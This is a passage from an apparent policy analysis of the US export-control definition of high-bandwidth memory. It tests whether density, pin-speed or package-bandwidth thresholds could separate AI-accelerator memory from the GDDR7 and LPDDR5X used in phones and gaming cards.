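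The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set another threshold, 3.3 GB/s per mm², in *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*. A licence exception lets an exporter ship a controlled product without applying for a licence if the transaction meets set conditions. Here, the memory's bandwidth density must be below 3.3 GB/s per mm², and the exporter must be headquartered in the United States or a listed partner country. The exporter must also sell directly to the designer of the finished chip and ship directly to the packaging site, with checks on where the memory goes.

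BIS wanted to let US and allied companies continue packaging work that did not raise security concerns. Its 2024 rule described HBM with a bandwidth density of 3.3 or more as of "greater sensitivity". BIS's notice about the exception, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71*, calls the eligible memory "certain less advanced HBM units".

Neither description names a generation, but judging by the densities above, the line separates most HBM2 from HBM2E and everything later. The fastest HBM2 is almost exactly on the line. At 307 GB/s and 92 mm², its density is 3.34 GB/s per mm², which does not qualify, but a stack just over 1% larger would, so exporters of that part would need its exact dimensions and speed.

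Drawing the line between HBM2 and HBM2E makes sense for a control aimed at Chinese accelerators. Huawei's Ascend 910C gets about 3.2 TB/s from eight stacks, or 400 GB/s each, which is typical of HBM2E. On the assumed HBM2E footprint, those stacks would have a bandwidth density of about 3.6 GB/s per mm² and fall outside the exception. HBM2 has other uses, such as in programmable chips for network equipment, and the exception can spare their designers some licence applications.

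The first line determines which memory BIS controls, and the second determines how heavy the burden is. A control on GDDR or LPDDR could use the same structure, with a low first line that covers the memory in most accelerators and a higher second line below which trusted buyers can skip the licence. This would reduce the burden of controlling consumer packages, but not the number of packages controlled. It would depend on exporters being able to track each shipment, which is easier with a few HBM customers than with the whole phone industry.

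### The text in force in December 2026

The definition appears to be unchanged since 2024. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. Companies had until 31 January 2025 to comment, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) then extended the deadline to 14 March. When BIS reprinted the whole entry in February, it kept the threshold at 2 and mentioned no industry comments on the density measure.

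Two rules from earlier in 2026 dealt with other matters. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its review of licence applications for certain finished accelerators going to China. In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave chip designers more time to apply for approved status.

The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and is mainly meant to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. BIS's summary of the rule mentions no change to the HBM definition, and neither does the list of changes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The guide also notes that the new data-centre control leaves out 3A090.c.

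The November rule does affect another provision that mentions HBM. Since January 2025, BIS has told chip factories and packaging firms to presume that a processor made with advanced manufacturing technology is a controlled data-centre chip. One way to overcome the presumption is for a trusted firm to package the chip and attest that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. As of February 2025, the limit was due to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, but only for chips without HBM. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule narrows the options for overcoming the presumption for designers without approved or authorised status, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

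BIS thus treats the absence of HBM as evidence that a chip is less likely to be an AI accelerator. That was reasonable when nearly all large accelerators used HBM, but it favours designs that use GDDR or LPDDR. The effect is probably small for the most powerful chips, since Nvidia's H100, from 2022, already had 80 billion transistors, twice the highest limit. A smaller inference chip could benefit more.

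### Why one number was enough

A single number could separate HBM from other DRAM because HBM has far more data pins in the same space. Density can be broken down as follows:

density = data pins per mm² × pin speed ÷ 8

An ordinary HBM2 stack has about 11 data pins per square millimetre. A 12 by 14 mm GDDR7 package has 32 pins over 168 mm², or about 0.19 per square millimetre, so HBM2's pin density is nearly 60 times as high. Each GDDR7 pin runs up to 16 times as fast, but HBM2 still has between three and four times the bandwidth density.

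The solder balls on a GDDR package are most of a millimetre apart, so a factory can mount it on an ordinary circuit board. The contacts under an HBM stack are about a twentieth of a millimetre apart, which requires the finer wiring of an interposer. GDDR makers can raise the pin speed with each generation, but they can't approach HBM's number of pins without giving up the cheap board that makes GDDR attractive.

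The slowest HBM2 in the table scores 2.2, while GDDR7 at 32 Gb/s scores about 0.8 and standard LPDDR5X packages score less. Any threshold between 0.8 and 2.2 would have sorted these products in the same way. BIS set its threshold near the top of that range, which left room for consumer memory to become faster but only a thin margin below the slowest HBM2. That was a sensible choice, because newer HBM was moving further above the threshold and HBM2 that slow was of little use for frontier AI.

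The gap in density would not protect consumer devices that used HBM, as some once did. AMD's Radeon RX Vega 64, a mass-market gaming card from 2017, had two HBM2 stacks that together supplied about 484 GB/s. Each stack had a bandwidth density of about 2.6 GB/s per square millimeter, so a rule like 3A090.c would have covered the card's memory. By 2024, gaming cards had returned to GDDR, mainly because it was cheaper. BIS still noted in its 2024 rule that HBM might in certain cases go into consumer electronics that raise no concern about advanced AI.

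BIS had more difficulty with another DRAM definition, which it uses to restrict equipment and services for advanced memory factories. The definition originally covered factories making DRAM with a half-pitch (half the spacing between repeated features on the die) of 18 nanometres or less. In December 2024, BIS replaced this with two thresholds taken from an industry roadmap: a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or storage of more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. But real 18-nanometre DRAM had larger cells than the roadmap's model, so the new thresholds missed some factories BIS meant to cover.

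Six weeks later, BIS loosened the limits to 0.0026 square micrometres and 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. It also added a test for whether a die has more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that link the dies in an HBM stack. The first two figures describe how finely a factory can make any DRAM, so they don't distinguish HBM from phone memory. The via count comes closer to identifying HBM, but a customs officer can't count vias without opening the component, whereas bandwidth and area are usually on the datasheet.

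## Applying the density test to GDDR7, LPDDR5X and stacked mobile memory

The simplest way to extend the US control to other memory would be to keep its formula and lower the threshold of 2 GB/s per square millimetre. A threshold low enough to cover the GDDR7 in AI cards would also cover the GDDR7 in gaming cards. Lowering the threshold would work even less well for LPDDR5X, because makers sell the same dies in packages of very different sizes, and package size can affect the calculated density more than speed does.

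### Densities of current packages

At 32 Gb/s per pin, a GDDR7 package has a bandwidth density of 128 GB/s ÷ 168 mm² = 0.76 GB/s per mm². At the standard's limit of 192 GB/s, or 48 Gb/s per pin, the density would be 1.14 GB/s per mm². To reach 2 GB/s per mm², a package of the same size would need a pin speed of 84 Gb/s, 75% above the limit.

The table below applies the formula to other packages. The bandwidths and densities are calculated from published dimensions, pin counts and speeds, and an asterisk marks an assumed area.

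| Memory | Package (mm) | Area (mm²) | Data pins | Pin speed (Gb/s) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Density (GB/s per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5 | – | 100* | 16 | 9.2 | 18 | 0.18 |
| GDDR6 | 12 × 14 | 168 | 32 | 20 | 80 | 0.48 |
| GDDR6X | 12 × 14 | 168 | 32 | 21 | 84 | 0.50 |
| GDDR7 | 12 × 14 | 168 | 32 | 28 | 112 | 0.67 |
| GDDR7 | 12 × 14 | 168 | 32 | 32 | 128 | 0.76 |
| GDDR7, limit of the standard | 12 × 14 | 168 | 32 | 48 | 192 | 1.14 |
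| LPDDR5X, half width | 12.4 × 15 | 186 | 32 | 8.5 | 34 | 0.18 |
| LPDDR5X, large | 14 × 14 | 196 | 64 | 8.5 | 68 | 0.35 |
| LPDDR5X, phone | 14 × 12.4 | 174 | 64 | 8.5 | 68 | 0.39 |
| LPDDR5X, phone | 14 × 12.4 | 174 | 64 | 10.7 | 85 | 0.49 |
| LPDDR5X, compact | 8 × 12.4 | 99 | 64 | 8.5 | 68 | 0.69 |
| LPDDR5X, compact | 7 × 12.4 | 87 | 64 | 8.5 | 68 | 0.79 |

The GDDR figures differ only because the speeds differ. The package has stayed the same size since GDDR5 (Shilov, 2024, *Micron's GDDR7 Chip Smiles for the Camera*). GDDR7 has 86 more contacts than GDDR6, and makers fitted them in by using smaller solder balls placed slightly closer together.

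LPDDR5X packages vary in size. Most of the dimensions in the table come from Micron's *LPDDR5X SDRAM*, a datasheet for packages built from the Y52P die. The phone package's dimensions come from a datasheet of the same name for a newer die, Y52Q. The SSD Review's *Micron Ships Industry-First 1y LPDDR5X* gives the same length and width for Micron's latest phone memory.

DDR5 is far below the threshold for any reasonable package size. TrendForce (2025) gives a top speed of 9,200 MT/s for a new Micron DDR5 chip, and the widest common DDR5 chips have 16 data pins. Choe (2025), an analyst at the teardown firm TechInsights, lists an SK Hynix DDR5 die at 38 mm². Even a package no larger than that die would have a density below 0.5.

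### What a lower threshold would cover

A threshold meant to cover Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 would have to be just under 0.67, say 0.66, because the card uses GDDR7 rated at 28 Gb/s. That threshold would also cover the matching memory in the RTX 5090.

A threshold of 0.70 would spare the RTX 5090, but it would also miss the RTX PRO 6000. *ISSCC 2026*, a review of a chip-design conference (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026), reports that Nvidia's cheaper gaming card, the RTX 5080, has GDDR7 at 30 Gb/s. That works out to 0.71, so the rule would cover the RTX 5080's memory but not that of the more powerful RTX 5090.

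For LPDDR5X, a threshold of 0.66 would spare the phones whose package sizes are known. A 64-pin package at 10.7 Gb/s, the speed in a 2026 flagship Android phone, would exceed the threshold only if it were smaller than about 129 mm². Micron's phone package is 174 mm² and has a density of 0.49 at that speed. Its pins would have to run at more than 14 Gb/s for it to reach 0.66.

The iPhone 15 Pro would probably be below the threshold too. AppleInsider's *iPhone 15 Pro first to use new incredibly dense Micron memory chips* reports that a teardown found the Y52P die in the phone, in memory described as LPDDR5. Ordinary LPDDR5 runs at up to 6.4 Gb/s, so a 64-pin package would have to be smaller than 78 mm² to exceed the threshold. None of the packages in Micron's two datasheets is that small.

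Compact packages would exceed the threshold even at 8.5 Gb/s. Micron offers them with 8 or 16 GB, and two would fill the memory bus of a thin laptop. The datasheet does not list the devices that use them. One version is 0.675 mm thick, almost as thin as the phone package, so some may go into phones. A phone maker that moved the memory from on top of the processor to beside it could also switch to a compact package. The memory would then exceed the threshold without being any faster.

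Intel's D-series accelerator could fall on either side of the threshold because Intel has not published the size of its memory packages. Each of the twenty packages appears to deliver 77 GB/s. The density would be 0.77 GB/s per mm² if the packages measure 8 by 12.4 mm, and 0.39 if they measure 14 by 14 mm.

| Threshold (GB/s per mm²) | AI memory covered | Consumer memory covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2, the US rule | None of the packages above | None of the packages above |
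| 0.70 | GDDR7 at 32 Gb/s, planned for the original Rubin CPX; LPDDR5X at 9.6 Gb/s in compact packages | GDDR7 in the RTX 5080; LPDDR5X at 8.5 Gb/s in the smallest package |
| 0.66 | As above, plus GDDR7 in the RTX PRO 6000 | As above, plus GDDR7 in the RTX 5090 and LPDDR5X at 8.5 Gb/s in both compact sizes |
| 0.39 | As above, plus LPDDR5X at 9.6 Gb/s in the large package | As above, plus phone memory at 8.5 Gb/s or more and the faster kinds of GDDR6 |

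To be sure of covering Intel's card, a government would therefore need a threshold of about 0.39. The large package has a density of 0.392 at 9.6 Gb/s, while phone memory has a density of 0.393 at 8.5 Gb/s. Any threshold that covered this accelerator memory would also cover phone memory that is more than 10% slower.

### Why package area is a poor measure

Micron's Y52P packages show how much the result depends on packaging alone. The 8 GB, 64-pin version comes in three package sizes. All three contain four dies and run at 8.5 Gb/s, but their densities range from 0.35 to 0.79. Micron also sells an 8 GB version with four dies but only 32 data pins, in a 12.4 by 15 mm package. Its density is 0.18, less than a quarter of the highest figure.

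The area of a package depends largely on how it connects to the rest of the device. Micron's 14 by 14 mm package has 441 solder balls, or about two per square millimetre, while the 7 by 12.4 mm package has 563, or more than six per square millimetre. Balls this close together need a circuit board with finer wiring. A phone package must also have an outline and contacts that fit the processor package underneath.

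Unlike an HBM maker, a company that builds accelerators with LPDDR5X can lower the memory's density by using more of the circuit board. If Intel's card used compact packages, replacing all twenty with the large ones would take up about 19 cm² more board and lower the density from 0.77 to 0.39. The longer connections might make the board harder to design, but the memory would have the same capacity and bandwidth.

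GDDR7 makers could avoid a threshold of 0.66 with even less effort. Lengthening a 28 Gb/s package from 14 mm to 14.15 mm would bring its density just below that threshold without moving the solder balls. The package would have to be about 15.6 mm long to fall below a threshold of 0.60. That would be more awkward, but a large server card could probably fit it.

A density threshold for memory on a circuit board therefore burdens the wrong buyers. Makers of thin laptops and phones pay for compact parts because they have little room, while accelerator makers can often use larger ones. A rule could remove the incentive to enlarge packages by calculating density from the smallest package in which a maker sells a given die. But Micron lists both a phone package and a compact package for its Y52Q die, so at 8.5 Gb/s the phone memory would count as 0.69 instead of 0.39, and a threshold of 0.66 would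 cover it.

### Die area as an alternative

Calculating density from die area rather than package area would stop makers from lowering the density by using a bigger package. The rule would have to define die area precisely, though, because most LPDDR5X packages contain several dies. It could count either the footprint of the stack or the combined area of all its dies. The figures in this part are calculated from measured die areas or published storage densities.

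Counting only the footprint would bring phone memory up to the existing US threshold. Choe lists a 16-gigabit (2 GB) Samsung LPDDR5X die at 36.7 mm². Four such dies with 16 data pins each, stacked directly on top of one another, would have a density of 2.3 GB/s per mm² at 10.7 Gb/s per pin. Arranging them in two side-by-side stacks would halve the density. The result would therefore depend on how the dies are arranged inside the package, which the buyer may never see.

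GDDR7 dies would give similar figures. Ahmad and colleagues report that Samsung's GDDR7 stores 0.192 gigabits per square millimetre on an older manufacturing process and 0.309 on a newer one. A 2 GB die would therefore measure about 83 mm² on the older process and 52 mm² on the newer one. At 28 Gb/s per pin, the bandwidth densities would be 1.3 and 2.2 GB/s per mm² respectively. Only the newer die would cross the US threshold, because it is smaller, although both run at the same speed.

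Counting the combined area of the dies gives worse results. An HBM3E stack of eight DRAM dies, each nearly as large as the 121 mm² stack, has about 970 mm² of memory silicon and a density of 1.2. Both GDDR7 dies have higher densities, so a threshold that covered HBM would also cover gaming memory. Adding dies to a stack increases its capacity but usually not its bandwidth, so the higher-capacity stacks that AI buyers often want would have lower densities.

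The same problem arises with GDDR7. TechInsights' *Samsung K4VOF165ZC D1b 12 Gb GDDR7 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* found two 12-gigabit dies in one of Samsung's 3 GB packages. At Samsung's newer storage density, the two dies would cover about 78 mm² in total and have a bandwidth density of 1.4 at 28 Gb/s, compared with 2.2 for a single-die 2 GB package.

Die area would also be harder to check. Micron's datasheets give the dimensions of its packages but not of its dies. Analysts such as those at TechInsights measure dies by opening packages, which customs officers could do only for a few samples. A government could require makers to declare die area, but even an accurate figure would not distinguish memory for phones from memory for server cards, because the silicon is much the same in both. Yole Group's *LPDDR5(X) Comparison 2024* (2024) includes memory from the same Micron part family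 as the 8 GB packages above, taken from high-end smartphones.

### Vision Pro memory and the existing threshold

Some consumer memory probably exceeds the US threshold already. The R1 chip in Apple's Vision Pro headset processes images from the cameras and, according to Apple, has a memory bandwidth of 256 GB/s. TechInsights' *Apple Vision Pro Utiizes SK hynix DRAM in R1 Chip* found two small SK Hynix DRAM dies in the same package as the processor. The dies are low-latency wide-I/O memory, a type of DRAM that has many relatively slow data pins and sits close to the processor.

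Each die has 512 data pins running at 2 Gb/s each, or 128 GB/s in total, according to a Korean press article that Jimmyjames posted in translation in the online forum thread *The ‘R1’ and it’s RAM ifications*. Two dies would supply exactly the bandwidth that Apple gives. 9to5Mac (2023), citing the Korea Herald, reports that SK Hynix increased the number of pins eightfold, which is consistent with a rise from the 64 pins of an ordinary phone package to 512.

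The die's area is not public, but it would have to be at least 64 mm² for its bandwidth density to be 2 or less. That is very unlikely, because the die stores only one gigabit, a sixteenth as much as Samsung's 36.7 mm² LPDDR5X die. At 64 mm², it would store less than a tenth as much per square millimetre as Samsung's older GDDR7. At 20 mm², its bandwidth density would be 6.4, close to that of HBM3.

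The US control on HBM should not apply to the headset or to a finished R1 chip, because the R1 is mainly a processor. It is less clear whether the control covers the bare DRAM dies, because the rule's formula uses the area of a package or stack and a single bare die is neither. If BIS used the area of the die, SK Hynix would probably need a licence to sell this memory to a Chinese headset maker.

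Such a licence requirement would do little to limit AI, because an accelerator designer would need 1,024 of these dies to match the 128 GB of memory in Huawei's Ascend 950PR. The burden on consumers would also be small, since the Korean article expected Apple to make at most a million headsets a year.

### "Mobile HBM"

Samsung and SK Hynix are developing wide memory with enough capacity for phones to run language models. *Mobile HBM*, from heise online, describes stacks of LPDDR dies with 256 or 512 data pins, compared with 64 in a current phone package. JEDEC published standards for wide memory more than a decade ago, and Sony used it in its PlayStation Vita games console.

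heise online calculates that a stack running at 8.5 Gb/s would deliver 272 GB/s with 256 pins or 544 GB/s with 512. Neither company has published package dimensions, so the densities below assume two of Micron's current LPDDR5X sizes.

| Data pins | Pin speed (Gb/s) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Density at 14 × 12.4 mm | Density at 8 × 12.4 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 8.5 | 272 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 256 | 10.7 | 341 | 1.97 | 3.4 |
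| 512 | 8.5 | 544 | 3.1 | 5.5 |

A 512-pin stack would exceed the US threshold in either package. A 256-pin stack would exceed it only in the smaller package, though at 10.7 Gb/s it would be just below the threshold in the larger one.

TweakTown's *Samsung to launch next-gen LPW DRAM for on-device AI in 2028* (2025) reports that the chief technology officer of Samsung's chip division said the first mobile products with Samsung's version would appear in 2028. However, TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Develops Mobile HBM Packaging With Copper Pillars, Bandwidth Up 15%–30%* (2026) describes the timeline as unclear, partly because strong demand for server HBM could divert Samsung's resources.

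The performance is also uncertain. Today's phone packages use thin bond wires, which TrendForce says limit data connections to roughly 128 to 256. Samsung is trying to replace the wires with copper pillars less than a hundredth of a millimetre thick, which can bend or break. The reported bandwidth gain of 15% to 30% is far smaller than the increases heise online calculated, though it may be relative to Samsung's earlier copper-pillar design. If the gain were relative to current phone memory, the density would rise from 0.49 to at most 0.64, well below the US threshold.

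SK Hynix is working on two designs that a density rule would treat differently. One, called High Bandwidth Storage, stacks mobile DRAM with flash memory. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Explores High-Bandwidth Storage Stacking NAND and DRAM* (2025) reports that the stack has up to 16 layers, and the later TrendForce article reports that it sits beside the phone's processor. A customs officer could measure such a stack before assembly, but the rule does not specify how to treat a stack that combines DRAM with flash.

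In the other design, SK Hynix would place a bare DRAM die directly on the phone's processor, with many vertical connections between them. LeiTech, which describes the plan, reports that SK Hynix has not disclosed how it would do this. The finished component would count as a processor under the US rule, but the DRAM dies would be stand-alone memory when SK Hynix shipped them for assembly. The same memory could therefore be controlled or not, depending on where the companies joined it to the processor.

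If Samsung or SK Hynix sold mobile HBM as a separate package above the threshold, Chinese phone makers would be affected most. BIS's presumption of denial would keep them from buying the memory, while Apple and Samsung could put it in their own phones. The existing threshold would then restrict a consumer product, but it would also keep useful memory from Chinese accelerator makers. Three 512-pin packages would supply about 1.6 TB/s, as much bandwidth as all the memory on an Ascend 950PR.

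## Cutoffs by pin speed and by bandwidth per package

Taking package area out of the test would stop makers from lowering a package's score by enlarging the package. A rule could then limit pin speed or package bandwidth, but neither separates AI memory from consumer memory. Flagship phones have the fastest LPDDR5X, and gaming cards run GDDR7 at least as fast as the professional and AI cards on sale. Lowering a pin-speed cutoff would therefore affect consumer devices first. A cap on package bandwidth has the same problem, and an accelerator designer can make up the lost bandwidth by using more packages.

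### Which devices have the fastest pins

The table ranks devices by the speed at which their memory runs. The last column gives the calculated bandwidth of one package in each device. An asterisk marks a figure inferred from other specifications.

| Device | Main use | Pin speed (Gb/s) | Data pins in use per package | Package bandwidth in use (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GDDR7** | | | | |
| Rubin CPX, original design (cancelled) | AI | 32 | 16* | 64 |
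| RTX 5080 | Gaming | 30 | 32 | 120 |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 28 | 32 | 112 |
| RTX PRO 6000, workstation | Professional and AI | 28 | 16 | 56 |
| RTX PRO 5000 | Professional and AI | 28* | 16* | 56 |
| RTX PRO 6000, server | AI and other server work | 25* | 16 | 50 |
| **LPDDR5 and LPDDR5X** | | | | |
| Flagship phone (Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5) | Consumer | 10.7 | 64 | 85 |
| Thin laptop (Intel Core Ultra Series 3) | Consumer | 9.6 | 64 | 77 |
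| Intel GPU D-series | AI | 9.6* | 64* | 77 |
| Nvidia Vera | AI servers | 9.6* | 32* | 38 |
| Laptop (Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme) | Consumer | 9.5 | 64 | 76 |
| Large-memory PC (AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395) | Consumer | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| Mac Studio (Apple M3 Ultra) | Consumer | 6.4* | 128* | 102 |

Of the GDDR7 cards Nvidia has sold, the RTX 5080, a gaming card, has the highest pin speed. TechPowerUp, a hardware database, lists it at 30 Gb/s and the more expensive RTX 5090 at 28 Gb/s. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 Uses 30 Gbps GDDR7 Memory Dies* describes the RTX 5080 as the only card in its series with memory faster than 28 Gb/s. None of the professional cards has a higher pin speed than the RTX 5080. Nvidia (2026) lists the RTX PRO 5000 at 1,344 GB/s on a 384-bit bus, which works out to 28 Gb/s per pin.

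The card most clearly meant for AI servers has the slowest GDDR7 in the table, at about 25 Gb/s per pin, judging by the bandwidth in Nvidia's *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition* (2025). Nvidia markets this version for uses including data-centre inference and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and it has no fans of its own.

Designers often use fast pins to make up for having few of them. The RTX 5080 has a 256-bit bus, half the width of the RTX 5090's, so even at 30 Gb/s per pin its bandwidth is only 960 GB/s. A phone has room for one memory package with 64 data pins, so its designers can raise bandwidth mainly by running those pins faster. Intel's accelerator has 1,280 data pins, so Intel could run them at a more ordinary speed.

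The evidence on LPDDR5X in AI servers is thinner than that on GDDR7. The speeds for Intel's card and for Vera are inferred from total bandwidth, and the speeds in Qualcomm's AI200 and Huawei's Ascend 950PR are unknown. LPDDR5X speeds in phones are well documented. Qualcomm's *Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 product brief* gives a maximum memory clock of 5,300 MHz, which is about 10.6 Gb/s per pin because LPDDR5X transfers data twice per clock cycle.

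Memory makers have also introduced each faster grade of LPDDR5X with a phone chip. In 2022 Samsung raised its top speed from 7.5 to 8.5 Gb/s on Qualcomm's mobile platform (Converge Digest). A year later Micron paired its 9.6 Gb/s memory with the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 (Shilov, 2023, *Micron and SK hynix Ship LPDDR5-9600 Memory for Next-Gen Smartphones*). In 2024 Samsung validated 10.7 Gb/s memory on a MediaTek phone processor (권, 2026, *삼성전자 메모리 LPDDR6, 퀄컴 차세대 AP서 세계 최초 검증*).

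Many phones do not use the fastest grade. Notebookcheck notes that the Xiaomi 15 Ultra, an expensive phone from 2025, supports 8,533 MT/s, although memory makers already had 10.7 Gb/s parts. It also reports that a leaker on X found shipping entries for two test devices with the next Qualcomm chip, one at 9,600 MT/s and the other at 10,660. A cutoff just below 10.7 Gb/s would therefore cover only some flagship phones and no accelerator whose memory speed is known.

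### Speed grades and what they guarantee

A speed grade is the maker's guarantee that a part will work at a given data rate. Dies made to the same design vary slightly, and some can switch faster than others. The maker tests finished parts at set voltages and temperatures, sorts them by the speed at which they pass, and includes the grade in the part number. Micron's GDDR7 parts, for example, use 28 or 32.

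A package's speed grade is a minimum, and the maker leaves a safety margin above it. Makers can also sell fast parts under a slower label when they have more orders for the slower grade. A buyer who receives a 28 Gb/s package therefore does not know how much faster it could run.

A buyer can try to run memory faster than its rated grade, because the processor sends the memory its clock signal and the card's designer decides how fast the pins run. Whether the pins run reliably at that speed depends on the memory die, the processor's interface, the length and quality of the wiring, the voltage and the temperature. Converge Digest attributes Samsung's 13% gain, from 7.5 to 8.5 Gb/s, to better signalling between the processor and the memory, so a package's top speed depends partly on the device around it.

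A pin-speed rule has to specify which of three speeds it means:

| Speed in the rule | How an official would check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rated maximum | Read the part number and the datasheet | A maker can print a lower grade on the same part |
| Tested maximum | Run samples in a laboratory | The result depends on the test board, voltage, temperature and accepted error rate |
| Speed in use | Inspect the finished device and its settings | The memory has no such speed when it ships as a component, and firmware can change it later |

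Whether a rule uses the memory's speed in use or its rated speed can change whether a particular card's memory is covered. For example, a rule covering GDDR7 faster than 26 Gb/s would cover the memory in the RTX 5090 but not the RTX PRO 6000 server card if it used speed in use. If it used rated speed, it would probably cover both, because Micron's brochure lists no grade below 28 Gb/s.

The RTX 5080 raises a similar difficulty. Its memory runs at 30 Gb/s, but Micron's brochure lists no 30 Gb/s grade, so a card with Micron memory would presumably need packages rated at 32 Gb/s. Nvidia told Wccftech that it would use several memory suppliers for the card, starting with Samsung. Two RTX 5080s could therefore contain memory with different ratings, and a cutoff at 31 Gb/s might cover the packages in one but not the other.

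The rated maximum speed is the most practical choice for stand-alone memory because an official can check it without special equipment. To discourage false labels, a rule could use the highest published speed, as BIS instructs for processors. That would stop a maker from advertising 32 Gb/s to one customer and certifying 27 Gb/s for the same part number to another.

It would not stop a maker from creating a new part number with a lower speed grade. A stricter rule could assign every package the speed of the fastest grade made from the same die design. Micron's two GDDR7 grades have the same listed capacity, width and die revision, so both would count as 32 Gb/s. The test would therefore cover either all the gaming memory made from that die or none of it.

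### What a pin-speed cutoff would cover

A single pin-speed cutoff for all DRAM that was low enough to include HBM would also include flagship phone memory and all GDDR7. HBM4 pins run at about 8 Gb/s and HBM3E pins at about 9.2 Gb/s, slower than the pins in a flagship phone. Pin speed can be useful only if each kind of memory has its own cutoff.

A rule could control GDDR by pin speed without defining GDDR. Hardware Compass' *Xiaomi 18 Fold* (2026) gives 14.4 Gb/s as the top speed of LPDDR6, the successor to LPDDR5X, so any cutoff well above that would cover only graphics memory among the types discussed here. A cutoff for LPDDR would need a legal definition of LPDDR, and custom memory might fall outside that definition.

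The calculations below use rated speed where it is known and speed in use otherwise. They assume that the server card's memory is rated at 28 Gb/s.

| Cutoff | AI and professional memory covered | Consumer memory covered | AI memory missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR above 30 Gb/s | Memory planned for the original Rubin CPX | 32 Gb/s gaming memory, perhaps including some in the RTX 5080 | All RTX PRO cards in the ranking |
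| GDDR above 28 Gb/s | As above | All memory in the RTX 5080 | As above |
| GDDR above 27 Gb/s | As above, plus the RTX PRO cards | As above, plus the RTX 5090 and the other 28 Gb/s cards in its series | No GDDR7 card in the ranking |
| LPDDR above 10 Gb/s | None known | Flagship phones at 10.7 Gb/s | Intel's card and Vera |
| LPDDR above 9 Gb/s | Intel's card and Vera | As above, plus the two laptops in the ranking | Slower designs, possibly including Huawei's |

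The RTX PRO 6000 and the laptop RTX 5090 use the same 3 GB memory packages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell RTX Pro with up to 96GB of VRAM*, so no speed cutoff could separate one product's memory from the other's.

Accelerator makers could also comply with little loss of bandwidth. The server version of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 already has 11% less bandwidth than the workstation version, though no rule required the reduction. If GDDR7 above 27 Gb/s needed a licence, a memory maker could offer a 27 Gb/s grade, and a card that used it would have less than 4% less bandwidth than the workstation version. Gaming cards could use the same grade, so the cutoff would have little effect on players or on AI.

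With LPDDR, a designer can reach high bandwidth by using many slow pins instead of fast ones. For example, 32 packages with 64 data pins each, running at 6.4 Gb/s, the top speed of ordinary LPDDR5, would deliver 1,638 GB/s. At 4 GB per package, they would hold 128 GB. These totals almost exactly match the published figures for Huawei's Ascend 950PR. Huawei has not disclosed its layout, and other layouts would also fit, but an accelerator in that class does not need memory pins as fast as those in a 2026 laptop.

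### Package bandwidth and package width

For GDDR7, package bandwidth adds no information beyond pin speed. Smith and Shilov explain that the standard divides each package into four channels of eight data pins, for a total of 32. A standard package's bandwidth in GB/s is therefore always four times its pin speed in Gb/s, so a cutoff at 112 GB/s is equivalent to one at 28 Gb/s.

The two tests give different results if the rule counts bandwidth in use. Each package on the RTX PRO 6000 workstation card uses only two of its four channels and delivers 56 GB/s, half as much as an identical package would deliver on an RTX 5090 gaming card. A cutoff of 80 GB/s in use would cover the memory on the RTX 5090 but miss the memory on the RTX PRO 6000, which has three times the capacity. A rule should count all the data pins on the package at their rated speed.

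LPDDR5X packages vary more in width, but width does not separate consumer products from AI products. Phones use packages with 64 data pins, and laptops use packages with 64 or 32. heise online's *Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme* describes a laptop processor with a 192-bit bus and three memory packages, so each package has 64 data pins. The packages run at 9,523 MT/s and together supply 228 GB/s, or 76 GB/s each. Each of the twenty packages on Intel's accelerator supplies almost the same bandwidth.

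Nvidia's Vera appears to use 32-pin packages, which would deliver only about 38 GB/s each. This suits a server processor that needs a lot of capacity, since narrower packages let a designer attach more of them to the same bus. Apple's Mac Studio probably has 128-pin packages and would rank above every LPDDR5X product in the table in bandwidth per package, despite its slow pins.

A cutoff on LPDDR package bandwidth would therefore cover consumer memory first. A cutoff of 80 GB/s would cover the flagship phone (85 GB/s) and probably the Mac Studio (about 102 GB/s), but not Intel's accelerator (77 GB/s). To cover Intel's accelerator, the cutoff would have to drop to about 75 GB/s, which would also cover both laptops in the table. To cover Vera, it would have to drop below 38 GB/s, which would cover even a 68 GB/s phone package with 64 pins running at 8.5 Gb/s each.

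Accelerator designers could easily avoid a limit on bandwidth per package by using more packages with fewer pins each. Micron sells 8 GB LPDDR5X packages with 32 data pins as well as 64. If a rule covered packages above 70 GB/s, Intel could in principle fill its 1,280-bit bus with forty 32-pin packages instead of twenty 64-pin ones. The card would need more board space but keep its bandwidth, and with 8 GB packages its memory would double to 320 GB. Phone makers don't have this option if a phone has room for only one package, so they would have to accept slower memory.

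The newest phone memory increases the overlap. 권 reports that Samsung's 16 GB LPDDR6 runs at the same 10.7 Gb/s per pin as the fastest LPDDR5X but transfers up to 114 GB/s. That is a third more than the 85 GB/s of a flagship phone's LPDDR5X and slightly more than one of the RTX 5090's GDDR7 packages, which run at 28 Gb/s per pin. Any general cutoff on package bandwidth that covered those packages would also cover this phone memory.

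LPDDR6 also shows that a rule needs to define bandwidth. According to Hardware Compass, the standard's interface is 24 bits wide, so four interfaces would have 96 data pins. At 10.7 Gb/s, the usual formula gives 128 GB/s. Samsung's figure is a ninth lower, about 114 GB/s, because it excludes the 32 bits of supplementary information, such as error-checking bits, that LPDDR6 sends with every 256 bits of data. A cutoff of 120 GB/s would cover the package if the rule counted everything the pins carry, but not if it counted only data.

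### Replacing fast packages with more slow ones

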